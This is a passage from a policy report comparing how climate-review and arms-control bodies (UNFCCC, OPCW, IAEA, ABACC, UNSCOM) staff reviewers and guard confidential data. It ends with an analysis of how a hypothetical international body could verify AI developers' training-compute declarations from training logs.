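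Some subjects have been short of reviewers throughout. In 2008, the secretariat wanted three energy experts on each centralized team, since energy is the largest sector, but five of that year's eight teams had only two. It would also have liked a third expert on forests and land use, but the roster had too few.

Language further limits the choice of reviewers. Parties may report in any of the six official UN languages, but review teams work in English. An expert who reads Russian or Spanish may therefore review the same few countries year after year. If too few members can read a report, the team cannot examine it in depth.

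Developing countries have particular reasons to keep their experts at home. In UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), more than 20 Parties described relying on a few trained people and suffering when those people left. These experts are the obvious candidates for review teams, but they also have to write their own country's biennial transparency report. In the second half of 2026, the secretariat needed reviewers for about 30 Parties while governments were preparing reports due on 31 December.

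### Reviews that depend on voluntary money

The secretariat pays for reviews from a core budget, which Parties finance through set contributions, and from supplementary funds, which some governments choose to give on top. In 2018 and 2019, the core budget covered individual inventory reviews for only about half of the 44 Annex I Parties each year. The rest depended on supplementary funds arriving in time.

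The Paris reviews have the same weakness. In January 2026, the secretariat reported that the planned reviews would cost more than its allocated budget. The lead reviewers endorsed its plans for the rest of 2026 and 2027 on the understanding that supplementary money would arrive. This uncertainty about funding makes recruitment harder, because experts and their employers need dates well in advance and the secretariat may not know early enough what it can afford.

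Each team also needs support from secretariat staff, so more reviewers would not be enough without review officers who had time to coordinate them. Hanle and colleagues estimated in 2019 that full participation in the Paris system would require 98 of these officers, nearly four times as many as the secretariat then had.

### Which countries supply the reviewers

Countries have long differed in how many reviewers they supply. In 2008, experts from 13 Annex I Parties, including France, Poland and Portugal, took no part in inventory reviews. In the three years before Hanle and colleagues wrote, 73 Parties had nobody on a team reviewing developed countries' inventories or wider climate reports. Brazil supplied 38 experts, China 31 and Japan 30. A government that sends no reviewers still has its own report reviewed, so it can leave other countries to provide the reviewers.

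The balance rules used to be hard to meet because too few people from developing countries were qualified. In both 2008 and 2011, experts from these countries made up only about a third of those who served. In October 2025, however, the UNFCCC newsletter reported that a growing number of experts nominated by developed countries were declining to serve because of limited funding and other work, which restricted the secretariat's ability to meet the rules. Every team needs a lead reviewer from a developed country and one from a developing country, so these refusals can hold up a team that has enough other members.

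The senior reviewers are fairly evenly divided. UNFCCC's *Third Meeting of Lead Reviewers of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026), the participant list for the May meeting in Bonn, names 85 people, although the meeting's conclusions put the number at 87.

| Country group | People | Parties | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex I | 41 | 29 | Japan 4, Italy 3, United Kingdom 3 |
| Other | 44 | 28 | Brazil 4; China, Georgia, Mexico and South Africa 3 each |

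The secretariat chose whom to invite, so the near-equal numbers show that it can find enough lead reviewers from both groups for a meeting. Finding a pair for every review is harder. The spread within the groups is less even. Five countries account for 16 of the 44 people from outside Annex I, while India, Indonesia and Nigeria have nobody on the list. Only five participants come from least developed countries.

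Ordinary team members show a similar pattern. Experts from Western Europe and the countries grouped with it filled at least 109 of the 379 places in the first 50 reviews. Experts from Asia and the Pacific filled 71, those from Latin America and the Caribbean 70, those from Africa 56 and those from Eastern Europe 53. Experts from least developed countries filled only 16.

The United States, which has already left the Paris Agreement, announced in January 2026 that it would leave the Convention too. Withdrawal takes effect at least one year after formal notice, so the country remains a Party until at least January 2027. One American attended the lead reviewers' meeting in May. The secretariat's presentations of January and June 2026 describe shortages of experts and money but do not attribute either to the American decision. Refusals from developed countries were already rising before that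 decision.

The withdrawal will probably matter more once it takes effect. The United States would no longer owe a contribution to the core budget, and American experts would presumably need to be nominated by an intergovernmental organisation, since their government would no longer be a Party. Experts nominated by such organisations accounted for only three of the 379 participations in 2024 and 2025.

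### Ways to need fewer reviewers

The May 2026 review in Kigali covered Burkina Faso, Malawi, Niger and Rwanda together. At the average of 7.6 experts per Party, four separate teams would have had about 30 members in total. If each expert covers two countries, as Hanle and colleagues assume for centralized reviews, 15 would be enough. Jean told the lead reviewers in a presentation that officials from the four countries attended in person, and that five from each country also received training in the reporting software.

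Reviewers in such a group have less time for each country, and three of the four governments have to send their officials abroad. The arrangement still seems worthwhile for countries with little industry and short inventories. It would be riskier for a country with refineries, steelworks and hundreds of chemical plants, and the rules allow group reviews only for least developed countries and small island states. The lead reviewers want the secretariat to repeat the model, and the secretariat plans for eight Parties to have their reports reviewed in groups in 2027.

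The secretariat also intends to make far fewer visits. Jean's tentative schedule has visits for 42 of the 62 reviews in 2026 but only ten of the 80 in 2027. It also has 52 centralized reviews in Bonn and ten desk reviews for 2027. This saves travel and lets experts cover several Parties, but teams lose the chance to trace a figure back through the host's records. The ten desk reviews may also be hard to staff. Around 2019, only about four Parties a year had desk reviews, and the secretariat already struggled to find experts for them.

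Choosing experts from the region of the Party under review reduces travel costs and often solves the language problem. But the regions with the most reports still to come may have few reviewers to spare. African experts, for instance, filled only about 15 per cent of the places in the first 50 reviews. Neighbours may also be rivals, or allies in the climate negotiations, which could make other governments doubt the report. The secretariat can choose reviewers this way only up to a point, since the rules call for geographical balance.

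Automated checks like those in the simplified reviews take little of the experts' time. Under the present rules they cannot replace the review of a BTR, but similar tests could give a team a list of anomalies before it starts work. The lead reviewers have asked the secretariat to test AI tools for assessing the explanatory documents, if funding is available. People would still have to check the results, so it is uncertain how much time the tools would save.

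Review teams could also write shorter reports. Hanle and colleagues argue that reviewers feel obliged to record every fault, however small, and that long reports take longer to finish. They would let teams leave trivial problems out of the published report and keep them in working files for the Party. This change would require almost no extra resources and would reduce the work at the stage when experts tend to stop participating. However, outside readers would see less and would have to trust the team's judgement of what was trivial.

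A more drastic way to save reviewers' time would be to review only every second report from small emitters. Governments would have to change the rules, which they are due to review by 2028 anyway. An error could then go unreviewed for four years, and the compliance committee would wait longer to learn whether a problem was persistent. Even without this change, some Parties may wait nearly that long for a review if the backlog grows.

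### Ways to recruit and keep more of them

Hanle and colleagues propose paying reviewers. They estimate that covering all experts' time and travel would cost about US$4 million a year, part of which the secretariat already spends on travel. If all 184 Parties they counted reported every two years, this would come to roughly $43,000 per review. Experts would be paid only after finishing the work, as they were under the Clean Development Mechanism, a Kyoto Protocol scheme that issued credits for emission cuts in developing countries.

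Paying reviewers when they complete their reports deals directly with unfinished reports. It would also bring back retired officials and consultants who have no government to support them. It might do less for serving civil servants, whose employers may not let them accept the fee or spend time on reviews. The secretariat raised the possibility of payment in 2008, noting that Clean Development Mechanism experts were paid for comparable work. In 2026, the lead reviewers were still asking developed countries to fund their own experts.

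To raise the money, Hanle and colleagues suggest charging countries that do not contribute reviewers. Each country would owe the cost of a number of experts set by a formula like the one for UN dues, and could either send people or pay. Countries would no longer gain by leaving the work to others, but governments would have to agree to the plan, including those that now contribute nothing. In 2008 the secretariat suggested a milder step, asking Annex I Parties to commit a minimum number of experts.

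They also propose a standing body of experts to do the preliminary analysis of every report. A team of three to five nominated experts would then investigate the doubtful points, question the Party and approve the findings. Reviewing 133 reports this way would take 400 to 670 places on review teams instead of about 1,010. The standing experts would see many inventories, so they could apply the rules more evenly than temporary teams. But they would need salaries, and this small permanent group would have great influence over which problems the teams looked at. A tired team might also approve the group's analysis without checking it.

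Wider nomination would cost less. Intergovernmental organisations can already nominate experts, and Hanle and colleagues propose that they also accept applications from individuals and observer organisations. Applicants would have to show relevant experience, pass the examinations and promise to serve on a minimum number of reviews. This would open the roster to competent researchers whose governments will not nominate them. But governments might have less confidence in reviewers no government had nominated, and someone would still have to pay for those reviewers' travel.

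Smaller measures could also help. The secretariat could publish how many reviews each expert has completed, which would reward reliable experts and show which countries contribute. The lead reviewers want more experts to qualify in several subjects, so that one person can fill two gaps. The secretariat now sends fewer surveys covering longer periods, which gives everyone more time to plan.

### The case for keeping nominated peers

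A small professional inspectorate would probably finish its reports sooner, but governments would lose much of what they gain from lending their officials. An expert who spends a week questioning another country's forestry estimates goes home knowing how to improve their own country's, and the 295 people who served in 2024 and 2025 took that experience back to many ministries and institutes. For a country with only a few trained compilers, that experience may be worth more than the review report.

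According to the October 2025 newsletter, some Parties said that reviews had made their own experts more eager to qualify as reviewers. A newsletter is unlikely to include complaints, but Hanle and colleagues, who are critical of much else, also consider the review process a powerful form of training. They value visits most because more of the host's staff can take part. Part of the money saved by the planned move away from visits will therefore come from training fewer people.

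Peer review also makes findings easier to accept. A government has less reason to suspect that the secretariat or a rival bloc is behind criticism when it comes from officials who do the same job elsewhere, half of them from countries like its own. This depends on the teams being balanced, and refusals from one group of countries can upset that balance.

The refusal rate has stayed close to 28 per cent despite changes to the examinations, the treaty and the size of the pool, which suggests that certifying more experts will not lower it on its own. Nominated experts could be paid when they complete a review, and it would still be peer review. Paying them and getting their employers to release them would address the reasons they give for refusing. A small permanent staff could take over the routine checks, as long as the nominated experts still had enough difficult work to learn from.

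## How arms-control inspectorates handle secrets and choose inspectors

Arms-control treaties mostly rely on paid inspectors instead of nominated peers, and these inspectors enter plants whose secrets could help a competitor or an enemy if leaked. The climate secretariat studied one such treaty before it drafted its confidentiality code in 2003. It borrowed some of the treaty's rules for people who read confidential information, but little of its process for responding to a leak.

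### What the climate secretariat found in 2002

The UNFCCC secretariat's *Treatment of Confidential Information by International Treaty Bodies and Organizations* (2002) compares seven sets of confidentiality rules: those of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, the convention on trade in endangered species (CITES), the World Trade Organization, the North American Free Trade Agreement, the European Environment Agency, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the American Freedom of Information Act.

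The rules differ in who decides that information is confidential. Under the Montreal Protocol, a government can declare its production data confidential without giving a reason. The North American agreement relies on each country's own law. Under CITES, the secretariat decides. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, either the state or the head of the inspectorate can.

The climate secretariat also found three ways of handling confidential data. A body can receive the data under a promise of secrecy, receive only totals or anonymous figures, or leave the data with a third party. Since 1976, fluorocarbon makers have reported their production to independent accountants, who combine the companies' figures before publication. The Montreal Protocol's secretariat also publishes totals. The climate secretariat advised that a total should cover at least three contributors, because if there are only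 two, as with two nitric acid firms, each can work out the other's output.

The Montreal Protocol lets a government that promises in writing to keep another government's confidential data secret see that data. By 2002, no government had used this right. Governments may have been satisfied with the totals, or may have wanted to avoid inviting similar requests about their own companies.

The comparison did not cover nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) had included them in an earlier survey of arms-control agreements.

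The 2003 climate code has several features that the secretariat had found elsewhere, including access only for people who need it, training for those people, and a duty of secrecy that continues after their work ends. It omits most of the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality arrangements, including levels of secrecy, a procedure for investigating leaks, a commission for disputes and an annual report on how the rules are working.

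Governments also slightly weakened the UNFCCC secretariat's draft. It would have required experts to pass a test on handling confidential data before they saw any, but the adopted code requires only instruction and training. The secretariat also wanted Parties to state how long their information should stay confidential, but the code omits this.

A lighter system was reasonable for a few production figures from chemical plants and metalworks. But in its 2002 comparison, the UNFCCC secretariat also marked military data as confidential at every stage, from compiling an inventory to reviewing it. The code gives military fuel data the same protection as factory production data.

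### How the chemical weapons regime classifies information

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires states to declare certain civilian chemical plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague employs inspectors to check the declarations. Suppose Arvenia has a plant that makes thiodiglycol, which is used in some inks but can also be used to make mustard gas. The inspectors need to know whether the plant makes what Arvenia has declared, but not who its customers are or what each one pays.

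Under OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex), information is confidential if Arvenia designates it so. The director-general can also classify information if a leak could damage Arvenia or the treaty. OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) distinguishes three levels according to the harm a leak could do.

| Level | Likely harm from a leak | Typical contents |
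|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the treaty | Routine correspondence, general reports on inspections |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished facts about production processes |
| Highly protected | Serious damage | Samples, process diagrams, lists of customers |

A declaration can fall under any of the three levels, depending on how sensitive the declaring state considers it. If an inspector sees something sensitive that Arvenia has not classified, the inspector must treat it as highly protected until Arvenia decides otherwise.

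The level does not determine who may read a document. Other member states routinely receive Arvenia's declarations, even highly protected ones, because they need them to judge whether Arvenia is complying. They must protect the declarations at the level Arvenia chose and, if asked, tell the OPCW how they have handled them and who has received them. In climate review, by contrast, other governments never see the confidential figures.

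Nobody can lower the classification of Arvenia's information without its written consent. But the policy forbids states from using confidentiality to hide violations, and Arvenia still has to demonstrate that it is complying. It fails to do so if it withholds too much information, however that information is classified.

The Annex also limits what the OPCW's own staff can see. Each job description specifies how much access to confidential information the post requires. The OPCW must notify Arvenia's government at least 30 days before an employee gains access to confidential information about activities there. Where possible, staff store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant. Employees sign secrecy agreements covering their employment and the following five years, and the Annex forbids them to disclose confidential information even after they leave.

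### Managed access at a plant

When inspectors arrive at the thiodiglycol plant, Arvenia can point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, and propose ways to protect them. The inspectors must consider these proposals. They may ask only for information they need, and may not record anything irrelevant that they happen to see. Their report contains only facts relevant to compliance.

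Arvenia can also keep the plant's diagrams and photographs locked up at the site. Inspectors study them there, so the OPCW never has to store them in The Hague. An agreement on each plant can specify in advance which areas inspectors enter, which records they read and how they take samples.

The treaty's rules on managed access are most extensive for a challenge inspection, which one state requests because it suspects another of cheating. The host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. It may also limit the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists.

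This last measure could protect the composition of Arvenia's ink while still detecting mustard gas. A full analysis would reveal every ingredient, but if the instrument reports only listed chemicals, the inspectors learn only whether the sample contains mustard gas or its precursors. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

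Such a test works well because the treaty lists the chemicals that matter. A similar test would be harder to design for a question without a fixed list of suspicious answers. States have never used the challenge procedure outside exercises, so nobody knows how well managed access would work if a government were hiding a weapons programme.

The state that requested the inspection may send an observer if the host agrees. Under the OPCW policy, the requesting state is responsible for any secrets the observer learns and must make sure its law penalizes disclosing them.

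### What happens after a leak

If Arvenia alleges that someone has leaked information about its plant, the director-general has to investigate. The OPCW policy sets out the steps:

1. The director-general makes a preliminary check of the evidence and may close the case if there is too little.
2. If the case goes ahead and concerns a state's interests, the director-general informs the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states. The director-general can suspend a suspected employee or cut off their access to information in the meantime.
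3. Investigators interview staff and may ask governments how they have handled the information. If the work takes more than three months, the director-general should send a progress report to those concerned.
4. The director-general writes a full report for the people and states involved, and a second version without the secrets for any other member state that asks.

An employee who leaked the information faces disciplinary measures. A former employee can lose pension-type benefits and be barred from future employment at the OPCW. In a serious case, the director-general can waive the person's immunity so that a national court can try them. The OPCW itself is not liable, so the ink company might recover its losses only from the individual.

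An inspector accused of a leak keeps immunity until the director-general has established that the inspector was individually responsible and that the leak caused damage. The inspector is therefore better protected than a climate reviewer, who normally has no immunity.

If Arvenia is dissatisfied with the investigation, it can turn to the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality. The commission has 20 members, four from each of five world regions, who serve in a personal capacity. It first tries to mediate, usually through a committee with one member from each region. If that fails, it reports the facts and makes non-binding recommendations on what to do next. It can impose a settlement only in a dispute between two states that have both agreed to arbitration.

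The commission seems to have spent most of its meetings preparing for cases. At one annual meeting, members practised handling a dispute (OPCW, 2016), and OPCW (2018) reported another simulation. The commission still meets every year. OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) records its twenty-seventh meeting and new members from Britain, Morocco and Iran. The lack of well-known cases may mean that leaks are rare, or that governments prefer to settle them privately.

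The OPCW's director-general can dismiss an inspector who breaches confidentiality, but can only ask other governments to act against a foreign minister who does so. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, a critical account of Russian and Syrian disputes with the OPCW, describes how Russia secretly obtained a confidential report by a Swiss laboratory after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned with a nerve agent in England in 2018. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted the report at a news conference. The director-general later told the Executive Council, apparently about this affair, that public arguments with member states were not in the organisation's interest.

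### How a state can refuse a chemical weapons inspector

Arvenia's government can object to an OPCW inspector before the inspector works there. Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, the OPCW sends every member state the proposed inspectors' names, nationalities and ranks, with descriptions of their qualifications and experience. Each state then has 30 days to reply.

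If Arvenia rejects someone in writing, that person cannot inspect there but can still work in other countries. Arvenia may also object to an inspector it has already accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, Arvenia cannot remove an accepted inspector from that team. If it rejects so many people that the OPCW cannot do its work, the director-general can take the matter to the Executive Council.

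The 30-day delay prevents a government from using an objection to stop an inspection that is about to start, but the government can still exclude every inspector of a certain nationality well in advance, as long as enough others remain.

### How nuclear safeguards treat inspectors and secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also employs its own inspectors. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states without nuclear weapons must let the agency check all their nuclear material. Safeguards agreements based on a 1972 model text set out the details.

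Under the model agreement, the director general of the IAEA sends a state each proposed inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. If the state refuses, or objects to the inspector at any later time, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, the IAEA's main decision-making body for safeguards.

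States that accept the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement the Board approved in 1997, have less opportunity to delay. If they do not object to an inspector within three months, the inspector is automatically accepted. They may still withdraw consent later.

The model agreement requires the agency to ask only for the information it needs and to protect commercial and industrial secrets. A state that considers a plant's design especially sensitive can have inspectors study the drawings on the premises instead of sending them to Vienna, as long as the drawings remain available there for later inspections. A state can also ask the agency to treat a sensitive process step as a closed area and measure the nuclear material that enters and leaves it.

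The agency cannot freely share inspection information with other governments. It can give the Board specific information about a state's safeguards when the Board needs it, and its own staff can see what their duties require. Under the Additional Protocol, states can arrange managed access to protect commercial secrets or knowledge that would help others build nuclear weapons. The arrangement must still allow inspectors to look for undeclared material and activities.

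### Brazil's hidden centrifuges at Resende

When Brazil was preparing to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, it tested how much a state may hide from inspectors. The plant uses centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that increase the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium for reactor fuel usually contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 and uranium for weapons about 90 per cent, and the same kind of centrifuge can produce uranium for both.

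Brazil put panels around the centrifuges, which its navy had developed, to protect what it described as valuable technology. In 2004, the IAEA asked to see more. Some outside analysts suspected that Brazil wanted to hide the origin of the design, which the panels could also have done.

Inspectors can check a good deal without seeing a centrifuge, because uranium that enters the plant must either leave or stay inside. The figures below are for an invented year in which a plant starts and ends with no uranium in its machines.

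| Material | Uranium (kg) | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium going in | 10,000 | 0.711% | 71.1 |
| Enriched uranium coming out | 1,111 | 4% | 44.4 |
| Depleted uranium coming out | 8,889 | 0.3% | 26.7 |

Together, the two outputs contain the 10,000 kilograms of uranium and the 71.1 kilograms of uranium-235 that went in. If someone removed 100 kilograms of the enriched uranium, inspectors who weighed the containers and sampled their contents would find 100 kilograms of uranium missing, including 4 kilograms of uranium-235.

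But this calculation would not reveal undeclared uranium. An operator could bring in another 5,000 kilograms through a hidden pipe, enrich it and remove it all without changing the declared figures. The inspectors therefore had good reason to inspect the pipes around the centrifuges, even if they did not need to know how the machines worked.

Brazil and the agency reached a settlement in November 2004. The centrifuges stayed out of sight, but inspectors could see more of the pipes, valves and connections leading to and from them. They could also measure the uranium going in and coming out. Brazil opened the plant in 2006.

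In the early 1980s, six governments and two inspectorates worked out arrangements that let IAEA inspectors enter the centrifuge halls of European commercial plants at short notice. The arrangements protected the design of the centrifuges while giving inspectors a better chance of noticing a secret connection. They also left inspectors with less information than they had at some other plants. Inspectors who cannot see the machines have more difficulty estimating how much a plant could produce or noticing that someone has rearranged it.

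### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

In 1991, Argentina and Brazil created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), with its headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, so Argentines inspect Brazilian plants such as Resende.

Argentina and Brazil had both developed enrichment outside full international inspection, partly under military governments, and each worried about the other's intentions. Their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites in the late 1980s, before formal inspections started, so the two countries had already built some trust when they created ABACC.

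ABACC has a small permanent staff and draws on about a hundred inspectors from Argentina and Brazil. Most work for nuclear authorities or research institutes at home and join ABACC for particular missions. During a mission, they answer to ABACC instead of their usual employer. The two governments propose the inspectors, and a commission with two members from each country approves the list.

Like climate review, ABACC borrows experts, but it deliberately sends them to inspect their country's former rival. An Argentine specialist has good reason to look closely at a Brazilian plant, but also some reason to be interested in its technology. ABACC's founding agreement forbids inspectors to disclose industrial secrets, and the panels at Resende also hid the centrifuges from Argentine inspectors.

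Two governments that inspect only each other could agree to overlook each other's violations. The IAEA therefore inspects too, under an agreement with Argentina, Brazil and ABACC, and has to reach its own conclusions. The two agencies share some equipment and coordinate visits to avoid duplicating work. The two countries learn about each other's plants directly through ABACC, and the IAEA's checks give other governments a reason to believe the results.

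### Iran withdraws its consent

Iran has several times used its right to refuse inspectors. In January 2007, it barred 38 people on the IAEA's list of inspectors after the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions. The agency said at the time that it still had enough inspectors to do its work.

The effect was more serious in September 2023, when Iran withdrew its consent for several inspectors who had already worked there. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said they were about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran and included enrichment experts. Iran accused the United States and three European governments of using the agency for political purposes. Grossi acknowledged that Iran had a formal right to refuse inspectors but called its use of that right disproportionate and unprecedented.

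In January of that year, inspectors on an unannounced visit to the enrichment plant at Fordow noticed that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without declaring it. A newly assigned inspector could have measured the same containers of uranium but, with less experience, might have missed the change in the piping.

The agency could still send other inspectors, who continued to measure Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium for almost two years after the decision. The agency therefore initially lost experience but not all access. In November 2024, Iran said it would consider accepting four more experienced inspectors. The Board passed a resolution criticising Iran that month, and Iran did not accept the inspectors.

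The agency lost much more in 2025. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, and the remaining inspectors left in early July. Some inspections resumed in late August. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September on how to proceed, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. As of January 2026, inspectors had visited sites that the bombing had spared but still had no access to the bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. They also could not check what had happened to the roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that the agency estimated Iran had before the attacks.

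The 2023 refusals showed that the model agreement has no quick remedy when a state removes the inspectors who know its plants best. The Board can criticise the state or refer it to the Security Council, but it cannot make the state admit a particular person. The refusals did not cause the breakdown, and accepting every inspector would not have prevented the bombing.

### Espionage under the United Nations flag in Iraq

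Iraq had no such right over the inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War. The Security Council had ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify that it did. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and often kept paying them. UNSCOM also relied on those governments for intelligence about what Iraq was hiding.

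Some of this cooperation helped the inspections. UNSCOM used listening equipment to follow Iraqi security officials who were moving documents and weapons parts before inspectors arrived. The American government also used the inspections for its own purposes. In early 1999, The Washington Post and other newspapers reported that American intelligence personnel had hidden equipment in UNSCOM's remote camera network to intercept Iraqi military communications. According to The Post, UNSCOM's leaders did not know about it. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied allowing governments to use the commission for spying.

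Iraq had accused American inspectors of spying long before these reports appeared. In November 1997, it expelled them, and UNSCOM withdrew most of the rest of its team. They all returned about a week later, after Russia helped negotiate an agreement. In December 1998, UNSCOM left again shortly before American and British forces bombed Iraq, and it never returned. Iraq's complaints about espionage were partly an excuse, since it concealed weapons information from UNSCOM, but the later reports gave those complaints some support.

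In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them inspection data in return. Inspectors no longer worked for governments that lent them to the UN, but these changes could not guarantee that none would secretly help their own country.

The Iraqi case shows why a host may want to refuse particular inspectors, and the Iranian case shows how it can abuse the right to do so. The chemical weapons rules are a compromise, because a state can object to inspectors in advance but cannot change a team at the last moment. It can still turn away experienced people whose work it dislikes.

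| Body | Who employs the reviewer | Who can refuse one | Where reviewers read the data | What a breach brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC climate review | Usually a home government or institute | A focal point can refuse to nominate its own experts; the reviewed Party has no veto over individuals | In the host country, in Bonn or through an encrypted system | Removal, a ban from later reviews and possible legal action |
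| OPCW | The OPCW | The host state, but not after the OPCW announces an inspection | At the plant or in The Hague; member states also receive declarations | Investigation, discipline and possible loss of immunity |
| IAEA | The IAEA | The host state at any time; the Board can consider repeated refusals | At the plant or in Vienna; especially sensitive designs can stay at the plant | Discipline and possible loss of immunity |
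| ABACC | Usually an institution in Brazil or Argentina; ABACC directs the mission | The two governments, through their joint commission | At the plant or in Rio de Janeiro | Action by ABACC or the inspector's home country; a government's serious violation lets the other suspend or end the agreement |
| UNSCOM, 1991–99 | Mostly the government that lent the expert | Iraq had no right to refuse | At Iraqi sites, in Baghdad or in New York; some data reached governments | The Security Council replaced UNSCOM after the spying reports |

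## How outside reviewers could read a company's training logs

Nuclear inspectors can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves a plant without seeing a centrifuge. A compute-review body, the hypothetical international body that would check declarations of training compute, would find it harder to get the evidence it needs without seeing a developer's secrets. Some of the records that show how much computation a developer used also show how it built its model.

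### What a training log contains

A training log is a collection of records from several sources. The software that assigns work to the chips records which chips ran which job, and when. In each training step, the model processes a batch of data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The training program adds a line to the log for each step, usually giving the time and the "loss", a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. The program also saves checkpoints, complete copies of the weights, so that engineers can resume the run after a failure. The engineers keep their own files on the model's structure, settings and test results.

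*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies keep one database of everything their chips do. One entry in the paper's mock-up is a research job that took 96,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). The entry lists the employee, chip type, model and dataset. A reviewer needs the chip type and the hours to count compute, but not the dataset.

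| Record | Does the count need it? | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Yes | How large a model the developer can train |
| Start, stop and restart times | Yes | When the next model may be ready |
| Time per step | Yes, for the achieved speed | How efficient the developer's software is |
| Operations per step | Yes, for the achieved speed | The model's size and structure |
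| Number format | Yes, because a chip's peak speed depends on it | A way to train more cheaply |
| Data mixture | No | Which data the developer found most useful |
| Learning rate and other settings | No | The results of expensive experiments |
| Loss and test scores | No | How good an unreleased model is |

The achieved speed is the hardest item to review without seeing the company's secrets. Developers usually express it as utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that the run reached. They calculate the speed by working out from the model's structure how many operations a step requires, then dividing by the time the step took. To check the result, a reviewer needs either the structure or another way to measure the speed.

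There is also a second way to estimate the total. For a standard language model, it is roughly

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the weights the model uses for each piece of text, and the tokens are the words or word fragments it trained on. The counts of both could serve as a cross-check, much as the reference approach does for fuel emissions, but developers often keep them secret.

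Some records that aren't needed for the arithmetic can help expose a forgery. One is the loss, which normally falls quickly at first and then more slowly, with occasional jumps when something goes wrong. A reviewer who sees that curve can judge whether the steps look real, but also learns how well the training went.

### A declaration 17 per cent below the threshold

Suppose a developer in Arvenia declares that it trained a model on 20,000 chips for 120 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the run reached 40 per cent utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is

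20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 120 × 86,400 ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The treaty threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. A rival government suspects that the run lasted 150 days or reached 50 per cent utilisation. Either would raise the total by a quarter, to 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over the threshold.

The run would also have crossed the threshold with about 24,100 chips instead of 20,000. Several smaller understatements could together have the same effect. If the true number of chips, utilisation and number of days were each 6.5 per cent higher than declared, the total would be just over 10²⁶.

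The length of the run is fairly easy to check. The job records should match the checkpoint dates, and reviewers can compare both with the electricity supplier's figures, which reveal almost nothing about the model. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the cluster uses about 80,600 megawatt-hours in 120 days and 100,800 in 150. If the developer reports a 120-day run but the bill matches 150 days, it might reply that the chips spent the other 30 days serving customers. Reviewers would then need the job records for those days as well.

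Power use is less helpful for settling the dispute over utilisation, because a chip waiting for data still draws a lot of power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the link between a job, its best achievable utilisation and its power use among the problems that still need research. Reviewers would therefore have to look at step times and operations per step. If the model uses 400 billion parameters for each token, the declared total implies about 34.6 trillion tokens and the suspected total about 43.2 trillion. The token count would settle the dispute, but checking it would show reviewers the model's size and how much data it trained on.

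| Point in dispute | Records that would settle it | Who needs to see them |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Purchase records, serial numbers, a count on site | A hardware reviewer |
| 120 or 150 days | Job records, checkpoint dates, electricity bills | The same reviewer |
| 40 or 50 per cent | Step times, number format, operations per step | One expert in large training runs, or a computer program |

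Other governments need only the answer, and in most cases nobody needs the data mixture.

Some disputes would be about which operations to count. After a failure, a run goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats the lost steps, so 150 days of work may produce only 120 days of progress. Many developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them, which can add up to a third to the operations. A developer that leaves out the recalculation could honestly report 40 per cent utilisation, while one that includes it reports 53 per cent. On the second count, the Arvenian total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The treaty would have to specify which count applies.

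It would also have to specify which chips and which stages of training count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that an agreement must specify the chip types it tracks, and considers only specialised AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses thresholds for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Under such a rule, the developer could admit to the extra 30 days of training but describe them as a later stage. Reviewers would then need to know what the jobs did as well as how long they ran.

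### Why a locked cabinet protects a log less well

A locked cabinet and a signed promise are probably enough to protect the output figures for Arvenia's nitric acid plant. A training log is more sensitive because it can contain lessons from experiments that cost many millions of dollars, and any rival with enough chips could apply them immediately.

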